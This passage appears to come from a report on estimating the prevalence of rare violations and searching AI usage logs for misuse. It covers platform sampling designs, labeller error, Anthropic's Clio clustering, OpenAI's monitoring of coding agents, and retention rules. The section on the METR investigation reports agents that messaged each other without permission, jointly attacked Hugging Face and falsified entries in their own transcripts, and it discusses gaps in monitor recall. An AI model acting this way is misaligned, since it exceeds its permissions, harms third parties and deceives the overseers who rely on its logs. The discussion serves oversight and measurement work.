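| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times as many | 5.0% |

Pinterest keeps the prevalence itself confidential, but these figures limit how rare the violations can be. By the paper's planning formula, detecting a 6.5% change in area B takes at least 530 violations in each day's sample. Sampling by views alone would have found about 46 among the same 100,000 items, which puts the true prevalence at 0.05% or more. (This assumes that the budget, the lift and the detectable change all describe the same set-up, and the paper calls its configurations only representative.)

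Even in the rarest of the three areas, violations would then be about 50 times as common as misuse on the hypothetical service. If that service's operator had area B's budget and the same lift, it would find about 11 cases a day. At best, the smallest weekly change it could detect would be about 44%.

### How far to trust the score

Finding more violations doesn't always make the estimate more precise. To study the trade-off, Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% broke a rule. Violating items scored 0.8 on average and harmless ones 0.2. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items and measured how much the estimates varied.

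| Exponent on the score | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size, as a share of labels | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | about 5% | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

The 100% and 5% figures are not in the paper but follow from the simulation's set-up. Raising the exponent from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Achieving the same narrowing with the exponent at 0 would take 3.4 times as many labels. Average estimates stayed within 1% of the true value for exponents up to 2. At an exponent of 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1.

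The weights cause the collapse. At an exponent of 4, an item that scored 0.1 counts about 4,000 times as much as one that scored 0.8, so a handful of low-scoring items, nearly all harmless, determines the result. These items distort the denominator, where the simulation estimates total views from the sample.

A platform can read its total views from its logs, and the paper allows for using that exact number. It doesn't test the effect, but its score distributions imply that the interval at an exponent of 4 would then be roughly half as wide as at 1. An AI operator knows how many conversations its log holds and should divide by that number. Heavy weighting would still be risky on real traffic, because a new kind of misuse could easily score near zero, whereas fewer than one in a hundred of the simulated violations scored below 0.3.

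The right exponent also depends on calibration. If the scores were true probabilities, an exponent of 1 would do no better than ignoring them, and the square-root rule from the section on estimation would give 0.5. An exponent of 1 helped here because risk rose more steeply than the simulated scores did. An item that scored 0.2 had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the rule, while one that scored 0.8 had a 72% chance. So an operator shouldn't copy Pinterest's setting without a trial. Dobi and colleagues advise trying exponents of 0 and 1 for a few days, then choosing the smallest one that finds enough violations.

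They also tested score drift by making the scores worse at separating violations from harmless items.

| Drift | Bias | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2% | 1.9% | 43% | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.0% | 1.2% | 43% | 1.27 |
| Severe | +0.2% | 0.8% | 49% | 1.63 |

A stale score made the estimate less precise but left it correct on average, as theory predicts. Restoring the lost precision would take about 1.6 times as many labels after moderate drift and 2.7 times as many after severe drift. The effective sample size did not reflect this loss and even rose slightly, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

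Dobi and colleagues didn't fit any of these simulations to real data. Even the severe drift they simulated was fairly mild, since violations still scored 0.5 on average, compared with 0.29 for harmless items.

### When the labeller is wrong

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that the labeller has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. The measured prevalence is then

$$\theta^{(L)} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

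In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true prevalence is 0.1%, the false positive rate is also 0.1%, and recall is 90%. Out of ten million views, 10,000 are of violating content. The labeller catches 9,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 other views, so the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Missing half of the violations, with no false positives, would only halve the measured prevalence, whereas false positives can multiply it many times over. At the hypothetical service's base rate of 0.001%, the labeller in this example would overstate misuse by a factor of about 100.

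The usual remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It solves the equation above for the true prevalence:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. But the analyst has to know $f$ very accurately. If the validation estimate of $f$ were 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.12%, and if it were 0.2%, the corrected prevalence would be negative.

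Measuring such a small error rate takes many harmless examples. By the rule of three, the operator of the hypothetical log would need three million harmless examples without a single error to show that $f$ is below a tenth of the base rate.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or once the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. Publishing the uncorrected figure is reasonable for following a trend, because a constant error mostly cancels out in week-to-week comparisons, but the error matters more to anyone who wants to know the prevalence itself.

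*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation set, called a "golden set", that policy experts have labelled. It contains about as many violations as harmless items, and new additions favour material unlike what is already there. It is good for comparing labellers on difficult cases.

In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. A majority vote of three language-model calls lowered the false positive rate by 2.7 points compared with the human reviewer, but it also lowered recall by 5 points.

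These rates can't apply to ordinary views. A difference of 2.7 points is 27 times a prevalence of 0.1%, so false positives would far outnumber real violations. Pinterest therefore also sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers and weights their answers in the same way as the main estimate. This gives the error rates for the views that the metric covers, including any extra mistakes on risky or popular items.

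Labelling mistakes on low-scoring items distort the estimate most. In the thousand-item sample above, if the language model had wrongly labelled the one low-scoring violation, correcting that label would cut the estimate from 0.39% to 0.20%. When the estimate changes enough to trigger an alert, Pinterest reruns the labels and has experts check the violations that contribute most to the estimate.

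It treats sudden rises with particular suspicion because label errors inflate estimates of rare violations. The reasoning is sound, but a company that checks rises more closely than falls will tend to correct only the errors that make its estimates too high.

### Missing verdicts at YouTube

YouTube used a similar design several years earlier, with human reviewers. Liu reported in 2019 that sampling by score more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%, about as much as doubling the number of reviews would. As in Pinterest's simulation, precision improved less than the number of violations found would suggest.

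Liu also describes a problem that simulations tend to leave out: some verdicts arrive late. Suppose 10% of views are in a high-score band, where 10% are of violating videos, and 90% are in a low-score band, where 0.1% are. The true prevalence is 1.09%. YouTube samples 500 views from each band, but its reviewers start with the riskiest videos and have finished only half of the low-score ones when the report is due. Dividing the weighted total of violations by the number of finished reviews gives about 1.39%, because high-score videos are overrepresented in the finished reviews.

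Post-stratification corrects this by calculating the violation rate within each band and then weighting the rates by the bands' true shares of views. This brings the estimate back to 1.09% on average. It works if the missing verdicts within a band are like the others. If violations take longer to confirm than harmless videos do, no formula fixes the estimate, and Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing. An AI operator would face the same problem, since reviewers can dismiss a homework question in seconds but may need days to investigate a suspected attack.

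Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes the system two years later. It had four score bands plus a fifth for videos without a score, often because they were very new. YouTube reset the sample size for each band every day, based on violation rates over the previous 90 days, and waited 14 days after the end of a quarter for verdicts. Barnett suggested comparing the 90-day rates with those from a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average is slow to reflect changes.

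He tested the design on an invented population with a prevalence of 0.2%, using 4,000 reviews a day. The daily estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give about 0.071 and would need roughly 70% more reviews to match the design's precision. Splitting the four score bands into eight lowered the standard deviation only to 0.052.

Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published for the first quarter of 2021, when it put the violating share of views at 0.18%. (Barnett's conclusion gives the share as 0.01%, which contradicts his own table.)

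YouTube still publishes this rate with a 95% interval, which it says doesn't account for reviewers' accuracy. The rate leaves out spam and most livestreams. YouTube also warns that data from parts of March and April 2020 may not be representative, because the pandemic left it without enough reviewers to finish the samples. YouTube's current description doesn't mention score bands, so it isn't clear how much of the design Barnett saw is still in use.

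The violation rate also changes when the rules change. YouTube reports that a stricter policy on online gambling in early 2025 raised its rate slightly. An AI operator that widened its definition of misuse would see the same effect, and could measure it by labeling a stored sample under both definitions.

### Meta's upper limits and changing labels

Meta samples views and has people label them. When two reviewers check the same sample and disagree, a third decides. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. For instance, if violations were more common in Groups than in the main feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. It publishes the result as a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%.

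For the rarest violations, Meta finds too few examples to estimate a range, so it gives only an upper limit. In its example, terrorist propaganda accounts for at most 0.04% of views, or 4 in 10,000. A uniform sample of 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit. On the hypothetical service, 0.04% would be 4,000 conversations a day, forty times the actual number of misuse cases. Meta says such a limit can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in how common the violations are.

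Meta's recent reports show how much labelling can affect the published ranges. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and states that views of such content didn't increase. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes rises in several categories largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflow.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for another rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. The estimate rose by more than three times the width of the earlier range, which covered only sampling error.

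In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10%–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07%–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but if the labelling method changed in the same period, some of the fall could come from the new labels. Meta could separate the two effects by labelling one old sample with both methods and publishing the difference.

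### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can't verify most of these results. The people who evaluated Pinterest's system also worked there, and they withhold the prevalence levels and the quality of the underlying models. Outsiders can rerun the simulations but can't confirm that the real system finds 6 to 11 times as many violations. YouTube brought in an outside statistician, but Google paid for his assessment. He had no access to the data or code and didn't evaluate the reviewers, so his approval covers only the design of the sample, not the published numbers.

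Independent groups can measure violations in public posts. In Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers labelled exposure-weighted random samples of posts from six platforms. They found false or misleading information in about 25% of the TikTok posts and 15% of the Facebook posts on the topics they studied.

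These figures aren't comparable with Meta's fractions of a percent, because Science Feedback looked only at posts on selected public-interest topics and counted misinformation that may not break any platform rule. But its researchers themselves chose the definition and the labellers. They couldn't study private conversations with an AI model this way unless the company gave them access to its log.

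## How AI developers search usage logs for misuse and how long they keep records

AI developers search their logs for misuse in two main ways. They can start with conversations that a classifier scores as likely misuse, or group similar conversations and look for groups that look suspicious. Either search covers only the records that still exist, so a developer's deletion rules limit what it can find.

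### Grouping conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models. It takes a random sample of conversations and works in five steps:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation in about 100 tokens, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
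2. Another model turns each summary into a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings get nearby vectors.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into $k$ clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centre points, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Clio then drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
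5. A further check removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Most staff see only the descriptions that remain, and a few authorised people can open the conversations behind them.

Clio also sorts the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the summaries. At that rate, the hypothetical service could process its ten million daily conversations for about $4,900.

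Reviewers judged 96% of 200 Clio summaries accurate. The errors were mostly in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones, the ones that matter most in a search for misuse. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% of ordinary conversations and 84% of harmful ones in the right category.

About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a specific group, such as a small company. After the first step, this fell to about 1.5%, and in a test of 5,000 conversations, none of the final descriptions contained such details. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions, so they support their privacy claims with tests like this one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output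 despite these protections.

Anthropic's sampling method affects what Clio's clusters represent. One method samples Claude's replies and then keeps one per conversation, so a conversation with 20 replies is up to 20 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. The transcript also stops at the sampled reply, so Clio doesn't analyze anything after it. The other method, which Anthropic used to check its safety classifiers, samples whole conversations with equal probability.

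### Searching for misuse with clusters

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check so it can trace a cluster to particular accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. They read conversations from a suspicious cluster before they act, and Anthropic doesn't use clusters to ban anyone automatically.

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. Clio also found a network of accounts using identical instructions for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

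Anthropic also runs Clio when it doesn't know what to expect. After releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, Anthropic had a model pick out the conversations that used this ability and then clustered them. Before the 2024 US elections, it did the same with conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. Filtering first makes a rare topic a larger part of the sample, but misuse that the filter left out won't appear in the clusters.

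Anthropic has used Clio since February 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. That month, Anthropic also described a related way to monitor agents that operate computers, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries.

### Comparing clusters with classifier flags

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each a concern score from 1 to 5. Across clusters, the average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

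Clusters that the classifiers flagged often but that raised little concern pointed to false positives, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Possible false negatives appeared in clusters that raised much concern but had few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

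The 60% and 31% figures aren't recall, because some conversations in those clusters may have been acceptable. A correlation between cluster averages is also weak evidence that the classifier is accurate on individual conversations. For example, if 20 of a cluster's 100 conversations are harmful and the classifier flags 20 harmless ones instead, the share flagged matches the share that is harmful even though every flag is wrong.

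This comparison treated the concern score as the truth, but the evidence for the score is fairly thin. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84 on 200 conversations, but Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of those. Agreement is easier to achieve on such a set than on ordinary traffic, where nearly every conversation deserves the lowest score. If the classifiers and the concern score both miss a kind of misuse, its cluster looks harmless on both measures.

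### Many accounts or a single case

Clustering and top-k retention tend to find different kinds of misuse. Suppose 500 accounts on the hypothetical service send 5,000 spam requests in a day, each with a risk score near zero. A store of the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations would contain none of them. A random sample of 500,000 conversations would contain about 250, easily enough to form a cluster, even if nobody had anticipated that kind of spam.

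Clustering does little better at finding the ten cases of serious misuse that the service's classifier misses each day. The same sample would include one of them only about every other day, and that conversation would probably be placed in a cluster of harmless questions on a related subject. If the other 99 conversations in the cluster had a concern score of 1 and this one had a 5, the average would be 1.04. When Tamkin and colleagues plotted their clusters, they left out those below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. A cluster of this size would need about 19 conversations with a score of 5 to reach that level. They say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that any behaviour is absent.

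An operator could also cluster the records in its top-k store to help reviewers handle near-copies. To find misuse that the score doesn't measure, it has to cluster unflagged conversations too.

Developers publish some findings from these searches in threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned for activities such as fraud or covert propaganda. Investigators choose which cases to include. The cases show that a kind of misuse has occurred, but readers could estimate how common it is only if a report also stated how many records the investigators searched and how they selected those records.

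### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Developers can watch their own staff's use of AI more closely than their customers' use. In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, to review everything each agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

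That is between one moderate alert in 10,000 runs and one in 100,000, but the rate of misbehaviour may be different. The absence of top-level alerts doesn't prove that no run deserved one. If three runs had deserved one and the monitor had an independent 50% chance of recognising each, it would have had a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with other behaviour. This is reassuring about problems that employees notice, but it doesn't measure recall. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 runs, 200 in obvious ways, such as deleting someone's files, and 800 quietly. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and 80 of the quiet ones. Employees report 20 cases, all obvious. The monitor has flagged every reported case, but its recall is only 28%.

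Employee reports would provide an estimate of the monitor's recall if they were a random sample of all misbehaviour. Even then, a monitor that missed up to 14% of misbehaviour could still match 20 reports out of 20. Estimating recall from a non-random sample introduces a form of verification bias, and the usual remedies are to review random unflagged runs and plant test cases.

The 0.1% of traffic that isn't monitored comes mostly from unusual or local set-ups. If that percentage applies to runs, up to 10,000 in every ten million have no chance of being sampled. Agents may also be most likely to do something unexpected in unusual set-ups, so the monitored runs aren't necessarily representative of the rest.

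### The records behind the METR investigation

An incident in July 2026 shows how the choice of records can affect an investigation. Agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark began to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one employee of the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

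OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Each transcript covers one agent's run, so this set included at most about 40% of the agents that joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for their third visit. It selected these with a much simpler search for any mention of the agents' main message board.

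The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts, so about 180 must have been in both. The search for signs of intrusion had therefore found only about 15% of the transcripts that the simpler search found. METR significantly expanded and revised its report because of the return visits. A keyword search based on the known parts of an attack finds records that resemble those parts, much as a classifier finds the kinds of misuse it was trained on.

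To check the larger collection's coverage, the investigators then drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

This was a good use of a small probability sample because it drew on a source that the search hadn't selected to measure what the search had missed. But even if all 100 messages had matched, up to 3% of the messages on the board could have come from missing agents. The check also counts messages rather than agents. If 100 of the 1,200 agents on the board had written only ten messages each, they would account for under 2% of about 63,000 messages, and a sample of 100 would include none of their messages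 about one time in five. An agent that read the board but never wrote on it could not be sampled.

The investigators used another random sample to estimate how far one agent's influence had spread. That agent gave work to other agents, which often passed it on. Nine of the 30 runs sampled had received work that came directly or indirectly from the first agent. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but the investigators couldn't have estimated it at all from a selection of the most striking transcripts.

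Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators read very little themselves and gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out passages for people to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those in the transcripts, which could make the behaviour they were reviewing look more innocent than it was.

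GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts were its own. The investigators found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from a different family might not have the same biases, and comparing its selections with Sol's would at least have shown where the two differed.

The agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. No sampling method corrects for false records, so the monitored system shouldn't be able to write to the only copy of its log.

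Finally, the records had to be kept until someone asked for them. The incident ran from 8 to 13 July, and the third visit began on 15 August. If OpenAI had automatically deleted unflagged test transcripts after 30 days and hadn't suspended the rule, most of the second collection would have been gone by then. These were logs of the company's own tests, so keeping them didn't affect any customer's privacy.

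### How long developers keep customers' records

Anthropic can keep a chat much longer if its safety classifiers flag it as breaking the company's rules. It keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, for both organisations and consumers. If someone sends feedback on a chat, Anthropic keeps the data that came with the feedback for five years. It may keep records longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to fight violations.

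In an older page, *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic promised to keep safety scores for seven years for all products, without limiting this to flagged chats. The current wording covers only the scores of flagged chats. Old scores take little storage and are useful for recalibration, but a score attached to an account is also a judgement about a person, and a wrong one could stay on record for seven years.

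With a two-year limit, the hypothetical service would end up holding about 7.3 million harmless flagged conversations, along with about 66,000 cases of misuse.

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for businesses that want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while the customer keeps zero data retention.

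Two weeks later, Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing down after businesses complained. The headline was somewhat premature. Anthropic describes a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, but it is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026. The standard terms still apply to each customer until they have access to it.

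| Records | How long the developer keeps them |
|---|---|
| Text of flagged chats, Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores of flagged chats, Anthropic | Up to 7 years |
| Data sent with feedback, Anthropic | 5 years |
| Business use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic | 30 days |
| Business use with zero data retention, OpenAI's test system | Only a safety signal leaves the protected system |

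Clio excludes customers with zero data retention. The rate of misuse in the log is therefore higher than the rate across the whole service if these customers are more careful than average, and lower if some of them chose zero retention to avoid attention. It is impossible to tell from the log which is true.

### Legal minimums and limits

The law can require an operator both to keep records and to delete them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that EU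 safety rules already cover.

These duties don't create a general requirement to store conversations. A chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system merely because someone might misuse it, and an event log needn't contain the full text of a conversation or any model activations. An operator that wants to keep full conversations for six months to search for misuse will usually need another justification.

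The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of keeping it requires. The regulation sets no fixed number of days, so the company has to justify the period it chooses. Keeping a flagged conversation until an investigation ends is easier to justify than keeping everyone's conversations for years in case a future classifier finds something in them.

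A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removed those chats within 30 days. The order didn't cover business customers with zero data retention, and the duty to preserve new records ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

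OpenAI said that it held the data preserved under the order separately and would use it only to meet its legal obligations, so the order didn't create a better archive for finding misuse. But it did mean that a court could override a promise to delete users' chats.

### What later searches lose

Suppose the ten cases a day that the hypothetical service's classifier misses all use one new technique, and an outsider eventually tells the operator what to look for. The table shows how many cases the operator could then find if its search returned every one still in storage.

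| What the operator keeps | Tip after 60 days | Tip after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations for two years | 0 of 600 | 0 of 3,650 |
| Also everything else for 30 days | 300 of 600 | 300 of 3,650 |
| Also a random 1% of the rest for a year | about 303 of 600 | about 334 of 3,650 |

The two-year archive is useless here because the classifier never flagged the technique. An operator who searched it and found nothing could wrongly conclude that nobody had used the technique before. Thirty days of full records are enough to identify the accounts that are still active, but not to find the earliest cases or the people who have since stopped. The random 1% sample recovers only about 34 older cases in a year, but that is enough to estimate when the technique appeared and give developers some examples for training a new classifier.

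Deletion also stops an operator from running an improved probe on last month's unflagged conversations to discover how much the old one missed.

### What users gain from deletion

The 30-day store in this example contains 300 million conversations, of which 300 are the missed cases. The operator would keep about a million other conversations for each case it hoped to find. If the result of Anthropic's test applies here, about 30 million of the stored conversations would contain details that identify a person or a specific group.

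Deletion protects those people against events that the operator can't control. Once a conversation is deleted, a thief can't steal it, a court can't demand it and a future owner of the company can't use it for something else. Access controls and promises about use only work while everyone honours them. Tamkin and colleagues report that the civil-society experts they consulted about Clio raised government access to data as a concern. Governments outside the company's home country would also want access to a large archive of private conversations.

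Users also behave differently if they expect someone to keep what they write. A person who is worried about an illness or an abusive partner may ask an AI model only because the conversation feels private. Doctors and lawyers have duties of confidentiality that a developer's 30-day archive may make impossible to meet. Counts of misuse don't include the harm of discouraging these conversations, because the developer has no record of conversations that people avoided.

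The benefit of keeping everything is uncertain. A later search can find misuse only if somebody learns what to look for before the records expire and the misuse is recognisable in the text. When misuse is very rare, most unflagged records will never help anyone. A developer that deletes them promptly loses some ability to investigate, but it can reasonably accept that loss to keep its service confidential.

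### Keeping less than the full conversation

An operator can keep summaries instead of full conversations. Clio's 100-token summaries would take about 4 GB a day for the hypothetical service, compared with 80 GB for full conversations of 2,000 tokens. At the rates Tamkin and colleagues measured, about 150,000 of a day's summaries would contain private details, compared with a million of the full conversations. A later search would work only if the summary mentioned the relevant part of the request, so it would miss a new technique that differed from ordinary questions only in its details. The operator also couldn't run an activation probe on a summary.

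A signal like the one OpenAI is testing reveals much less. But if the text isn't kept, investigators can't check whether the signal was right, and developers can't later run a better detector on the conversations that produced no signal. Detection then depends on how well the detector works at the time of the conversation, so developers who rely on such a system have more reason to test it thoroughly with planted cases and to let outsiders do the same.

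Keeping records in storage that the customer controls leaves them available for later searches without adding them to the developer's archive. This suits a hospital or bank that wants to find out whether an employee or intruder has misused its account. It is less effective when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer would be holding the evidence.
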